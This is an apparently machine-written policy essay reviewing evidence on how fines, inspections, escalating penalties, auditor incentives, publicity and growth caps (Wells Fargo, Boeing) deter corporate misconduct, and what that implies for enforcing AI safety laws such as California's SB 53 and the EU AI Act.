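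Between 1988 and 1996, the mills reported 423 violations of the limits for two common types of pollution. Regulators imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000. That is about one fine for every 18 violations, or $2,700 per violation.

Yet each fine cut the chance of a violation across all the mills in the state by about 64% in the following year and by 27% in the year after that. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, so the effect was almost entirely what deterrence theory calls general deterrence. Shimshack and Ward think the mills had been unsure how willing their regulator was to punish anyone, and learned from a neighbour's fine that it was.

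The size of the fine mattered much less. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by 0.11%. If the same relationship held for bigger changes, doubling a fine would reduce violations by about 7%. This fits the finding on individual offenders that certainty deters more than severity. However, none of the fines exceeded $600,000, so we can infer little about what a billion-dollar fine would do.

Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations, but by less than a fine did, and the effect faded after a year. Inspections may still be important, because regulators already inspected each mill about once a year and the study can't show what would have happened without any inspections.

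In a basic analysis, mills that had received more inspections committed more violations, because regulators tend to inspect bad mills. Once Shimshack and Ward corrected for this, more inspections led to fewer violations. The same tendency could explain some of the odd results in the meta-analysis.

About 98% of the mills already complied in an average month, so the two-thirds reduction took the violation rate from roughly 2% to less than 1%. The estimate depends on 24 fines from eight of the 23 authorities. A regulator that starts imposing fines may be getting tougher in other ways that the data don't capture.

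The mills may also have hidden some violations, though Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present. Employees had a strong reason to report honestly, because they could go to jail for deliberately misreporting pollution, while the company paid the fine for the pollution itself. A similar rule for AI incidents might encourage honest reporting even if fines for the incidents were small.

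### Why companies comply when fines are small

In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington observed in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* that companies complied with pollution rules most of the time, even though regulators rarely inspected them and seldom fined the violators they found. Researchers call this the Harrington paradox. An expected fine of $2,700, for example, hardly seems enough to make a paper mill control its pollution.

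In Harrington's explanation, regulators treat companies differently depending on their record. A company with a good record faces few inspections and little punishment. If an inspector finds a violation, the company goes onto a watch list, where inspections are more frequent and fines are higher. It can get off the list only if an inspector finds it in compliance.

Suppose that complying costs a company $100,000 a year. Each year, the regulator has a 20% chance of inspecting the company if it has a good record and a 30% chance if it is on the watch list. A first violation only puts the company on the watch list, but a violation while on the list brings a $200,000 fine. The company values a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

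The expected fine on the watch list is 30% of $200,000, or $60,000. This is less than the cost of complying, so a company that considered only the current year would violate the rule. But complying gives the company a 30% chance of getting off the list. Its total future costs are worth about $509,000 today if it complies whenever it is on the list, compared with about $518,000 if it violates this year and complies on the list after that. A company that considers future costs therefore complies until it gets off the list.

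Over time, this company spends 40% of its years on the list, complies in all of them, and never pays a fine. If the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly and kept the $200,000 fine, the expected fine would be $48,000 a year and the company would never comply. Economists call the list's effect enforcement leverage, because the regulator gets more compliance from the same maximum fine.

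But leverage probably explains only part of the paradox, because complying 40% of the time is well short of 98%. A small gain from violating may explain another part. In a later paper on water pollution, *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, Shimshack and Ward (2018) point out that a plant can usually improve quickly by paying more attention to training, maintenance and operations, without buying expensive equipment. Violations can also hurt a company beyond the fine, for instance through bad publicity or a worse relationship with the regulator. A smaller g and a larger F make the mills' behaviour less puzzling.

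### Escalating penalties

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses something like Harrington's watch list for air pollution. It designates the worst offenders as high priority violators, which then face more inspections and higher fines.

A 2019 draft of *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer) describes a Texas oil refinery that went onto the list in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak. The next year, the refinery had a small release of pollution similar to earlier ones, but the regulator doubled the fine. It came off the list in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

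To find out how much escalation achieves, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) modeled when plants invest in pollution control, using seven years of records with more than 2.5 million quarterly observations of individual plants. In the published version of their paper, *Escalation of Scrutiny*, they estimated that without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher if total fines stayed the same, and that fines would have to rise by 519% to keep the damage constant.

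These figures come from simulations, since the EPA never abolished the system. Their accuracy depends on whether the model correctly describes how plants would respond to rules they have never faced. In their 2019 draft, Blundell and colleagues also found that making fines escalate even faster would have little long-term effect on pollution.

Shimshack and Ward give a reason to be careful about concentrating on the worst offenders. Every fine takes up a regulator's staff time and brings negotiations, appeals and political trouble. To keep up a believable threat, the regulator may have to bring ten cases a year against a company that violates a rule ten times a year, but only one case a decade against a company that violates it once a decade.

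In their notation, P is the expected penalty for a violation, V is the number of violations, and c is the regulator's cost for each dollar of expected penalty. The cost of maintaining the threat is

c × P × V

A higher P makes each case more expensive but also reduces V. Shimshack and Ward estimated from American water pollution data that one more sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators rather than frequent ones. Frequent violators responded more strongly to a higher expected penalty, but the cost of punishing them so often outweighed this stronger response.

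The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Blundell and colleagues found that abolishing escalating penalties would do a lot of harm, while Shimshack and Ward asked where to use the next sanction when regulators already punish frequent violators severely. Both studies suggest that regulators would gain little by making penalties escalate more steeply than they do now.

An AI regulator therefore shouldn't spend its whole budget on the developer with the most known incidents. It could also maintain a threat against developers with better records quite cheaply, as long as they believed it would act. But a case against a frontier developer could take years and a large legal team, so even occasional cases may be expensive.

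### Fines as prices

A small fine can also make behaviour worse. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four made no change.

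The number of late parents at the six centres roughly doubled after the fine was introduced, and it didn't fall when the centres dropped the fine three months later. Before the fine, parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but afterwards they could treat the extra time as a service they were paying for. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents who hadn't known how the centre would react to lateness learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge.

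The experiment is too narrow to support a case against fines in general, though it is often cited for one. It covered ten day-care centres and one very small fine, and the offenders were parents, not companies. A fine of 1,000 shekels would surely have made most of them arrive on time again. Modest fines reduced violations at the paper mills, so small fines don't always encourage companies to break rules. The mills learned from a fine that the regulator was stricter than they had thought, whereas the parents may have learned from theirs that the centres were more lenient.

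An AI law with a low maximum fine could increase violations, as the day-care fines did, if developers had previously feared something worse. A company that worried about public outrage or a criminal case might be relieved to find that skipping a test costs a few million dollars. This is less likely if the company faces consequences beyond the fine, such as a court order to change how it works.

### Inspections and publicity

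The best evidence on inspections comes from a natural experiment in California, where the state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

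Injuries at the inspected businesses fell by 9.4%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or made businesses more likely to close. The agency picked the businesses at random, so the result doesn't have the targeting problem that affects many other studies. The study also measures injuries, as Braithwaite wanted researchers to do. But it shows only the effect on inspected businesses, and it can't separate the fear of a fine from the benefit of an inspector pointing out a hazard.

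Publicity can extend the effect to other companies. In 2009, the federal workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about businesses with penalties above a cut-off, around $40,000 in most regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Matthew Johnson, 2020) compares the effects of penalties just above and just below the cut-off. The violations were about equally serious in both groups, so any difference should come from the press release.

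After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at businesses in the same sector within five kilometres of the business it named. Johnson calculated that the agency would have needed 210 inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Like the paper mills, these employers responded to what happened to a neighbour, even though the press release didn't change anybody's fine.

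Publicity might not deter AI developers as cheaply. Few people had heard of most of these local businesses' violations before the press release, but newspapers already cover frontier developers constantly, so a regulator's statement might add little. It would add more if it confirmed an allegation or revealed a violation that journalists couldn't have found.

### Auditors and monitors

Governments often leave detection to private auditors, and the company usually chooses and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether this makes auditors dishonest. They ran an experiment with the environmental regulator and 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

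About half the plants kept the normal system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. With the new incentives, auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

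This supports the argument from Bova's model that auditors need a reason to find violations. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements mattered most. The auditors were also measuring chimney smoke, and a second inspector can check that kind of measurement. If two experts tested an AI model for dangerous abilities and disagreed, it would be harder to tell which was wrong.

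*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) reports a less encouraging result from a second experiment in Gujarat. The experiment roughly doubled the number of inspections at half of 960 plants, and the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more than the others.

One reason is that more inspections raise p only if the regulator acts on what it finds, and this regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme polluters. Its ordinary inspections already targeted those plants well, so most of the extra visits went to plants it was unlikely to punish. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

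Companies also sometimes behave well only while someone is watching. Under US law, many air pollution monitors operate only one day in six, on a schedule that the EPA publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Eric Zou (2021) used satellite images to compare those days with the other five, and found that particle pollution in the monitored areas was 1.6% lower on days when the monitors ran. The gap was larger when an area risked breaking the legal limit.

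The average difference is small, and part of it may come from local governments, which issued more air quality warnings on monitored days. But the study shows that some pollution moved to days when nobody was measuring it. Shimshack and Ward acknowledged that their checks on the paper mills couldn't have detected this. A mill that cut its pollution only during an inspection would have reported its emissions accurately and still misled the inspector.

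An AI developer that knows when inspectors are coming could assign more staff to safety for the week of the visit. Unannounced visits would help counter this, and so would access to records from the months between visits.

### Offences that companies hide

Paper mills have to report their violations, but a company that commits fraud tries to conceal it. This makes p especially hard to estimate.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, found a way around this. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. All its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists, investors and regulators also paid these companies more attention.

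Suppose that this extra attention reveals fraud at 9% of Andersen's former clients, while normal attention reveals it at only 3% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra attention caught all of it, then normal attention catches one-third of fraud. These percentages are invented, but Dyck and colleagues estimated from real data that only about a third of corporate fraud is detected. They concluded that around 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud each year.

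The true detection rate would be lower if the new auditors missed some cases. It would be higher if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies, though Dyck and colleagues found little evidence of that. With a detection rate of one-third, the break-even fine is three times the gain, or more if some detected cases go unpunished.

A similar calculation for cartels, in which competitors secretly agree to keep prices high, suggests that penalties are too low. In *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy*, Connor and Lande (2012) compared the profits from American cartels with the expected cost of taking part. That cost included company fines, damages paid to customers, and fines and prison terms for managers, adjusted for the chance of being caught and convicted.

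Connor and Lande estimated that the combined penalties for cartels were only 9% to 21% of the level needed to deter them properly, so they recommended making the penalties about five times as large. By their figures, forming a cartel is usually a good investment, despite large fines and the threat of prison.

The calculation depends on uncertain numbers. Economists can study only discovered cartels, which may have made higher or lower profits than the rest. To estimate how much a cartel raised prices, they must also guess what prices would have been without it. And if cartels are this profitable, it is puzzling that more industries don't form them. Some managers may refuse because it is wrong, or because they fear prison more than the calculation assumes. Even so, penalties would be too low if Connor and Lande had overestimated the gap by a factor of two.

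### What separates factories from AI developers

A paper mill's permit limits how much pollution the mill may release, and the mill measures its releases every month. Its regulator can easily see when the mill breaks the limit and whether a fine helped. No such measurement exists for a safety test that an AI developer shortened from two months to two weeks. If a regulator learns of the shortcut only after an incident, the developer may have taken many others by then.

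The standards for AI are also less clear. OpenAI and the Midas Project read the same safety framework and disagreed about whether OpenAI had violated it. A mill can't argue like that about whether it exceeded a numerical limit. Vague standards raise the break-even fine because courts make more mistakes applying them. Regulators could reduce this problem with requirements that are easy to check, such as a minimum testing period, but companies can meet those without making their models much safer.

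Researchers could compare hundreds of similar mills, or 409 inspected businesses with 409 others, but there are too few frontier developers for such comparisons. If California fined one developer and the rest behaved better the next year, it would be hard to know whether the fine, a new technology or a change in the market was responsible. But having so few developers also makes the spillovers found in the paper mill and press release studies some of the most relevant findings for AI, as long as the fine is large enough for the other developers to care about.

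The greatest difference is the size of the gain. In the 2019 draft by Blundell and colleagues, a typical investment in pollution control cost a plant about as much as a $480,000 fine. The developer in the earlier examples earns $200 million a month from its model, so it would earn enough to cover the average mill's $48,000 fine in about ten minutes. A fine of that size could influence the developer only as a sign that something much worse might follow.

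The threat of future scrutiny also deters less in a race. In the watch-list example, the company complied because it valued a dollar next year at 90 cents today. If it valued that dollar at only 50 cents, it would accept the $60,000 expected fine and keep violating the rule. A developer that believes the next model will decide the race may care just as little about its future record with the regulator.

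Frontier developers are more like cartels and companies that commit fraud than like paper mills, because they are large, their gains can be enormous, and outsiders can't easily see their violations. The estimates for cartels and fraud suggest that ordinary penalties often fail under these conditions, because the penalties are too small or most offences stay hidden. US regulators have occasionally responded to serious misconduct by limiting a company's growth or output instead, as they did with Wells Fargo and Boeing.

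## What happens when the gain itself is reduced

Regulators rarely limit a company's growth in response to misconduct, so Wells Fargo and Boeing are two of very few cases. Criminologists have more experience with reducing the gain from an offence, mostly from studying thieves, whose gain depends on whether they can sell or spend what they steal.

The British criminologist Ronald Clarke argued that governments could prevent crime by changing the situations in which people offend, even if the people stayed the same. This approach is called situational crime prevention. *Situational crime prevention* (Clarke, 1980) describes the usual objection that physical obstacles only suppress the urge to offend, which then comes out on another occasion, perhaps more harmfully.

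Clarke and Derek Cornish later listed 25 techniques for preventing crime, including a group that reduces its rewards. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* gives examples from this group, such as putting ink tags on merchandise and monitoring pawn shops, where thieves sell stolen goods. Other techniques, such as steering locks and burglar alarms, make crime harder or riskier. The groups overlap. For example, the list counts disabling stolen phones as a way to make crime harder, but disabling a phone also makes it worth less.

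An ink tag ruins a coat for a thief but doesn't affect a paying customer, because the cashier removes it. Among limits on AI, the closest equivalent is a rule that lets a developer launch once it has shown that its model is safe, rather than a flat limit.

### Phones that are harder to resell

In September 2013, Apple released iOS 7, which included a lock to stop thieves from resetting and reusing a stolen iPhone. The Home Office's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014) compared daily thefts of iPhones and Samsung phones in London before and after the release. iPhone thefts rose at first, as they usually do when new models come out, but by early January 2014 thieves were taking between 3 and 15 fewer iPhones a day than expected from the earlier trend.

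Police intelligence also suggested that the black-market value of iPhones had dropped. The Home Office thought this was probably because people saw more risk in stealing or handling them. If so, thefts fell partly because the new software made detection seem more likely, and not only because it reduced the gain.

Phone theft also fell across England and Wales. According to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2016), the share of phone owners who had a phone stolen fell from 1.7% to 1.2% between the 2013/14 and 2014/15 crime surveys, the largest drop in recent years. The team considers it likely, but not certain, that better security played a significant part. In London, iPhone thefts fell from over 1,000 a week in 2014 to about 800 in 2015.

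American officials reported similar results. In the 12 months after Apple added the feature, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, according to Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015). But a Wall Street Journal analysis of four cities, described in RCR Wireless' *Does the kill switch work?*, found that thefts declined in San Francisco, Oakland and Austin but not in Seattle.

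Some thieves may have switched to other brands. Elmer-DeWitt (2014) reported that thefts of Apple devices in San Francisco had fallen by 38%, while thefts of Samsung devices had risen by 12%. Thieves stole many more Apple devices than Samsung devices, so the switch would have offset only a small part of the fall. For example, if they had been stealing 1,000 iPhones and 300 Samsungs, they would then have stolen 380 fewer iPhones and 36 more Samsungs.

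The benefit didn't last in London, because thieves found buyers abroad. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* describes a sample of 4,177 stolen iPhones. The lock was active on 70% of them, yet 84% later connected to Apple's network, mostly overseas. At least 54% of the phones must therefore have been both locked and reconnected, which is more than three-quarters of the locked ones. Thieves were clearly still able to sell locked phones, although a connection doesn't prove that someone could use the phone normally, and the police were still working with Apple to understand the data.

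In June 2026, London's Metropolitan Police and Apple agreed to share the identifiers of stolen devices, and Apple changed its security system worldwide to make stolen phones harder to reuse. The force's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks as* quotes its commissioner, Mark Rowley, as saying they were "driving up the risk for offenders while cutting off the reward." Phone thefts from people in London had fallen by 18% in the year to May 2026. Most of that fall can't be due to the agreement, which came at the end of the period. The police had also made hundreds of arrests and broken up a network that smuggled up to 40,000 stolen phones to China.

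The overseas buyers are the most useful part of this example for AI, because a limit on what a developer can earn in one market is much less effective if the developer can earn the same money in another.

### Less cash on the street

American welfare payments provide a better test, because the change was not aimed at street crime. Until the late 1990s, many people on welfare received paper cheques and cashed them at shops, so they carried a lot of cash on predictable days. The government then moved the payments onto debit cards to reduce fraud and stigma, and robbers and thieves could expect to find less cash.

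Missouri made the switch in eight phases between June 1997 and May 1998. *Less Cash, Less Crime* (Wright, Tekin and colleagues, 2014) could therefore compare monthly crime in counties that had switched with crime in counties that hadn't yet, allowing for each county's own long-term trend. The table shows the main estimates.

| Offence | Change after the switch | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
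| All crime | −9.8% | Yes |
| Assault | −12.5% | Yes |
| Larceny (theft without force or a break-in) | −9.6% | Yes |
| Burglary | −7.9% | Yes |
| Robbery | Small increase | No |
| Vehicle theft | Small increase | No |

A 9.8% fall is about 30 fewer crimes a month in a county of average size. Arrests for non-drug offences fell by 9.2%, so more active policing is unlikely to explain the fall in crime. Wright and colleagues estimated a slightly smaller overall reduction, 9.2%, in the version they published in 2017.

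Robbery didn't fall, which is odd because robbers want cash more than almost any other offenders do. Wright and colleagues explain that most Missouri counties had few or no robberies, so the estimate depends on very little data. When they treated only St. Louis and the county that contains Kansas City as having switched, the estimate became negative, but it still wasn't statistically significant in the most careful version.

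They also checked the effect on rape, which people don't commit for money, and report none. But their estimate was a 17% fall, larger than the fall in crime overall, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The check therefore can't rule out that something else reduced all kinds of crime in the counties that switched. The study is still good evidence that a smaller reward reduces crime, and it shows that a government can lower the reward for offenders while the people entitled to the money keep all of it.

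### Where offenders go instead

Displacement is a particular worry when a measure reduces the gain from one kind of offence, because the offender still wants money. Thieves could have travelled to Missouri counties that still paid in cash, but Wright and colleagues found that crime didn't rise in counties whose neighbours had switched. However, when they excluded the counties along the borders between the phases, only the fall in burglary remained significant.

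Reviews of situational prevention suggest that displacement is the exception. Guerette and Bowers (2009) made 574 checks for it across 102 evaluations and saw signs of it in 26% of the checks. In 27%, they saw crime also fall among targets that the measure didn't cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. In the 13 studies with enough data for the comparison, displacement was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

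The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns against treating these percentages as exact. Many of the studies had designs too weak to settle the question, and a few gave no data to support their findings. The reviewers counted anything "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Researchers know much more about crime that moves to the next street than about crime that moves further away or takes a different form.

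One reason for the low rate is that finding a new opportunity takes effort. In interviews from the 1980s, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another target if something prevented a burglary. A burglar who gives up loses little, but a frontier developer has spent billions of dollars on chips and staff that it must pay for whether or not it can release its next model. The developer therefore has a much stronger reason to find another use for them, and displacement could be more common among AI developers than in these reviews.

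### Whether people cheat more for more money

Reducing the gain should matter only if people respond to its size. Economists have tested this with an experiment in which someone rolls a die in private, reports the result and receives more money for a higher number. Researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can tell how much a large group lied from its average report.

In *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) pooled 90 such experiments with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. If each dot on the die pays $1, honest people earn an average of $3.50 and people who always report a six earn $6, but a typical group averages about $4.10. Larger stakes made little difference, even though the maximum gain ranged from a few cents to about $50.

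Despite this finding, reducing the gain may still reduce cheating when lies can't be exposed. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. In *Incentives and Cheating* (2017), Kajackaite and Gneezy tested what happens without the fear of exposure. In one version of their experiment, participants rolled a die and reported the number. In another, they first thought of a number, then rolled the die and reported whether the two matched. Higher stakes increased lying only in the second version, where nobody could expose a lie because the number existed only in the participant's head.

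The size of the gain may therefore matter most when nobody can prove that a person lied. Some safety shortcuts leave evidence, such as a test that appears in the plan but not in the logs, but others depend on what someone believed. If an executive says that a model seemed too weak to need a safeguard, an investigator may never be able to show that he thought otherwise. Better detection would do little about this kind of shortcut, so reducing the gain from it could be more useful.

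That argument extrapolates far from a laboratory result. The participants decided alone, with at most $50 at stake, while a developer's executives may have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. The executives can also share the blame with colleagues, which might make it easier to lie.

### Lenient tests and inflated share prices

Evidence from companies also suggests that a larger gain leads to more misconduct, though none of it comes from an experiment. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. A garage that fails a car may lose the customer, so it gains from being lenient. The gain is larger when other garages are nearby, because the customer can easily take the car elsewhere next time.

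Garages with more local competitors passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they had failed. The state regulated the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete by charging less, and leniency was one of the few other ways they could attract customers.

Busy areas with many garages may have different cars and drivers from other areas, and statistical controls can't account for every difference. But the result fits the experiment in Gujarat, where auditors reported more honestly once the plants no longer chose and paid them. If AI developers can choose their own safety auditors, adding more auditors to the market could make the audits worse.

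Research on executive pay is less consistent. A stock option lets an executive buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose that price is $40 and the share trades at $50, so the option is worth $10. If misleading accounts push the share to $60, the option's value doubles to $20, though the share has risen by only a fifth. If the truth comes out and the share falls to $20, the executive doesn't use the option, and he loses no more than he would have at $40.

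Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The Impact of Performance-Based Compensation on Misreporting*, studied large American companies, some of which later corrected their accounts. Companies were more likely to have misreported if the value of the chief executive's options depended heavily on the share price. Burns and Kedia found no such link for ordinary shares, salary or bonuses.

Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), however, matched chief executives who worked at similar companies and found no sign that accounting irregularities were more common where the chief executive had more at stake in the share price. The matching matters because fast-growing companies might both use more options and have more trouble with their accounts. Armstrong and other colleagues (2013) later found that misreporting was linked to pay that rewards risk-taking, and options reward it more than ordinary shares do.

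That would be useful for AI companies, because a board could then reduce the personal gain from a shortcut without paying anybody less. For example, it could replace a bonus for launching on time with shares that the executive can't sell for several years.

### The asset cap on Wells Fargo

Managers at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the US, pushed branch staff to sell each customer up to eight products. Many employees met their targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In September 2016, two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined the bank $185 million, about three days of its profits. The bank said it had fired around 5,300 employees over the practice, and it later raised its estimate of possibly unauthorised accounts to 3.5 million.

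The accounts earned almost nothing directly. In its first review, Wells Fargo found only a few million dollars in fees to refund. The larger gain came from investors, because the bank presented its sales per customer as proof that its strategy worked.

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo not to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, when it had assets of about $1.95 trillion. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, but it had to shrink elsewhere to make room for them. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors.

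To get the cap lifted, the bank had to write plans for stronger board oversight and better risk controls, get them approved, carry them out, and pass an independent review. In 2018, the bank expected the cap to be lifted in 2019, but the Federal Reserve didn't lift it until June 3, 2025, more than seven years after imposing it.

Wells Fargo first predicted that the cap would reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million. In August 2020, Bloomberg estimated that the cap had already cost the bank about $4 billion in profit. At that rate, it cost as much as the 2016 fines every six weeks. Its rival JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets at the end of 2017 to about $4 trillion at the end of 2024. Nobody knows how much Wells Fargo would have grown without the cap, because the scandal had also damaged its reputation.

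The bank hired a chief executive from outside in 2019. He later reported that it had about 10,000 more people working on risk and control than in 2018 and was spending about $2.5 billion more a year on both. Regulators gradually closed most of their other cases against the bank.

But the cap was only one of many pressures, any of which could have persuaded the bank to spend more on control. Wells Fargo paid another $1 billion to two regulators in April 2018 and $3 billion to settle federal investigations in February 2020. In December 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered it to pay $3.7 billion, including a $1.7 billion penalty, for mistreating borrowers and other customers. One regulator also banned a former chief executive from banking for life.

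The cap also had little to do with the original offence. An unauthorised account with no money in it adds nothing to a bank's assets, so staff could have opened millions more without coming near the limit. Wells Fargo had already removed the employees' gain by abolishing the sales targets in October 2016, more than a year before the cap. That step probably did more to stop unauthorised accounts than anything the Federal Reserve did later. The cap was meant to improve management across the whole bank, and it worked by costing the bank money every month that management stayed poor.

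The cap also hurt the public. It limited how many small businesses Wells Fargo could help during the pandemic, until the Federal Reserve loosened it in April 2020 so that the bank could make more emergency loans to them.

### The production limit on Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the plane's flight-control software. Most of this was compensation for airlines, and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million. The FAA's fines were much smaller. In 2021, for example, Boeing paid the agency $6.6 million, mainly for breaking promises in a 2015 safety settlement, and agreed to pay at least $17 million over faults in 737 production.

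On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers had opened the panel at the factory to make a repair, and Boeing couldn't find any record of who had removed the bolts.

The FAA grounded similar planes and, on January 24, said it would not let Boeing increase production of the MAX. In practice, that limited Boeing to 38 planes a month, though it had planned to reach 50 by 2025 or 2026. The FAA also put more inspectors in the factories and gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan for fixing its quality problems. Before raising production, Boeing had to convince the FAA that it could do so safely, and the two agreed to track six measures, such as hours of rework and shortages of parts.

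The limit's cost to Boeing is hard to estimate. If a plane brings in $50 million, the 12 extra planes in Boeing's plan would have added $600 million a month in revenue. The $3.1 million fine that the FAA proposed in September 2025, for safety violations around the time of the accident, equals less than four hours of that revenue. But Boeing couldn't have built those planes in 2024 even without the limit, because it slowed its factories to improve quality, suppliers delivered parts late, and a strike stopped production of the MAX for more than seven weeks. Boeing reached 38 planes a month only in the spring of 2025.

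In October 2025, the FAA allowed Boeing to raise production to 42 a month after inspectors reviewed its production lines. By then, Boeing had a new chief executive, had retrained workers, and had agreed to buy the supplier that made the panel. Boeing's total deliveries fell from 528 planes in 2023 to 348 in 2024, then rose to 600 in 2025.

The improvement can't be credited to the limit alone, because Boeing had many other reasons to change. Airlines were furious, the police could have been investigating its managers, and prosecutors reopened the earlier criminal case. Another serious accident might have ruined the company. For more than a year, Boeing built fewer planes than the limit allowed, so any effect the limit had in that period came from Boeing knowing that it couldn't grow later without the FAA's approval.

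Boeing also had thousands of unfilled orders for the MAX, and most of the customers could not switch to Airbus, which was sold out for years. Many of Boeing's sales were therefore postponed rather than lost. An AI developer would lose more from a similar delay, since its model might be out of date by the time the regulator allowed it to expand.

### A penalty that lasts until the company improves

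Both regulators imposed their limits after finding violations. When managers at Wells Fargo or Boeing were deciding how much to spend on control, a cap on growth was at most a remote possibility that depended on getting caught, so for the original misconduct the limits worked more like a large penalty, F, than like a reduction in the gain, g. The two cases therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a limit that applies to every company from the start, such as a general cap on compute.

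The cap on Wells Fargo differed from a fine because the bank could influence how much it lost. At the rate Bloomberg estimated, the cap cost the bank about $130 million a month, so finishing its reforms a year earlier would have saved about $1.6 billion. Once a company has paid a fine, it has no such reason to hurry. The regulators also only had to judge whether the bank had fixed the problem, without estimating the gain or the harm from the misconduct.

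Judging whether a company has improved enough to lift the limit requires people who know the company well. The Federal Reserve already had examiners at Wells Fargo, and the FAA had inspectors in Boeing's factories. Even so, the bank took years to satisfy the Federal Reserve. An AI regulator with a small staff might be unable to tell whether a developer had improved, and would then have to either lift the limit without knowing or leave it in place indefinitely.

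Growth limits also help the company's rivals. While Wells Fargo's assets were capped, JPMorgan added about $1.5 trillion in assets. Developers in a race should therefore fear a limit, which is consistent with the models in which slowing a careless developer deters better than a fine. But a regulator might hesitate to hold back one AI developer if the likely winner is a rival that is no more careful or is in another country.

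The evidence for reducing the gain is weaker than the evidence for detection. California's safety agency chose at random which businesses to inspect, so researchers could compare hundreds of them. No regulator has ever imposed growth limits at random. Regulators limited growth at Wells Fargo and Boeing when both companies were in exceptional trouble, and companies at their worst often improve somewhat even without intervention. The strongest evidence that a smaller gain reduces offending comes from the Missouri study, which concerns street crime.

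The two limits also lasted a long time by the standards of AI. Boeing waited 21 months for permission to build four more planes a month, and Wells Fargo waited 88 months for permission to grow. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time, so even a three-month limit could be a severe penalty, but only if the regulator can impose it within weeks of finding the violation.

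## Penalties and detection in current AI law

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that let governments fine frontier developers over safety. The state laws set maximum fines in dollars, while the EU's maximum rises with the developer's total sales.

### The maximum fines

California's SB 53 applies its fines to "large frontier developers," which are frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

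| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | What can trigger a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | Not publishing a required document, making a materially false statement about compliance, not reporting an incident, or breaking the developer's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | Breaking duties on safety frameworks, public statements and incident reports |
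| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | Breaking similar duties |
| Article 101 of the EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Breaking the rules for general-purpose AI models, giving the Commission misleading information, or refusing it access to a model |

Legislators weakened the penalties in SB 53 while amending the bill. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, one change cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and another exempted false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

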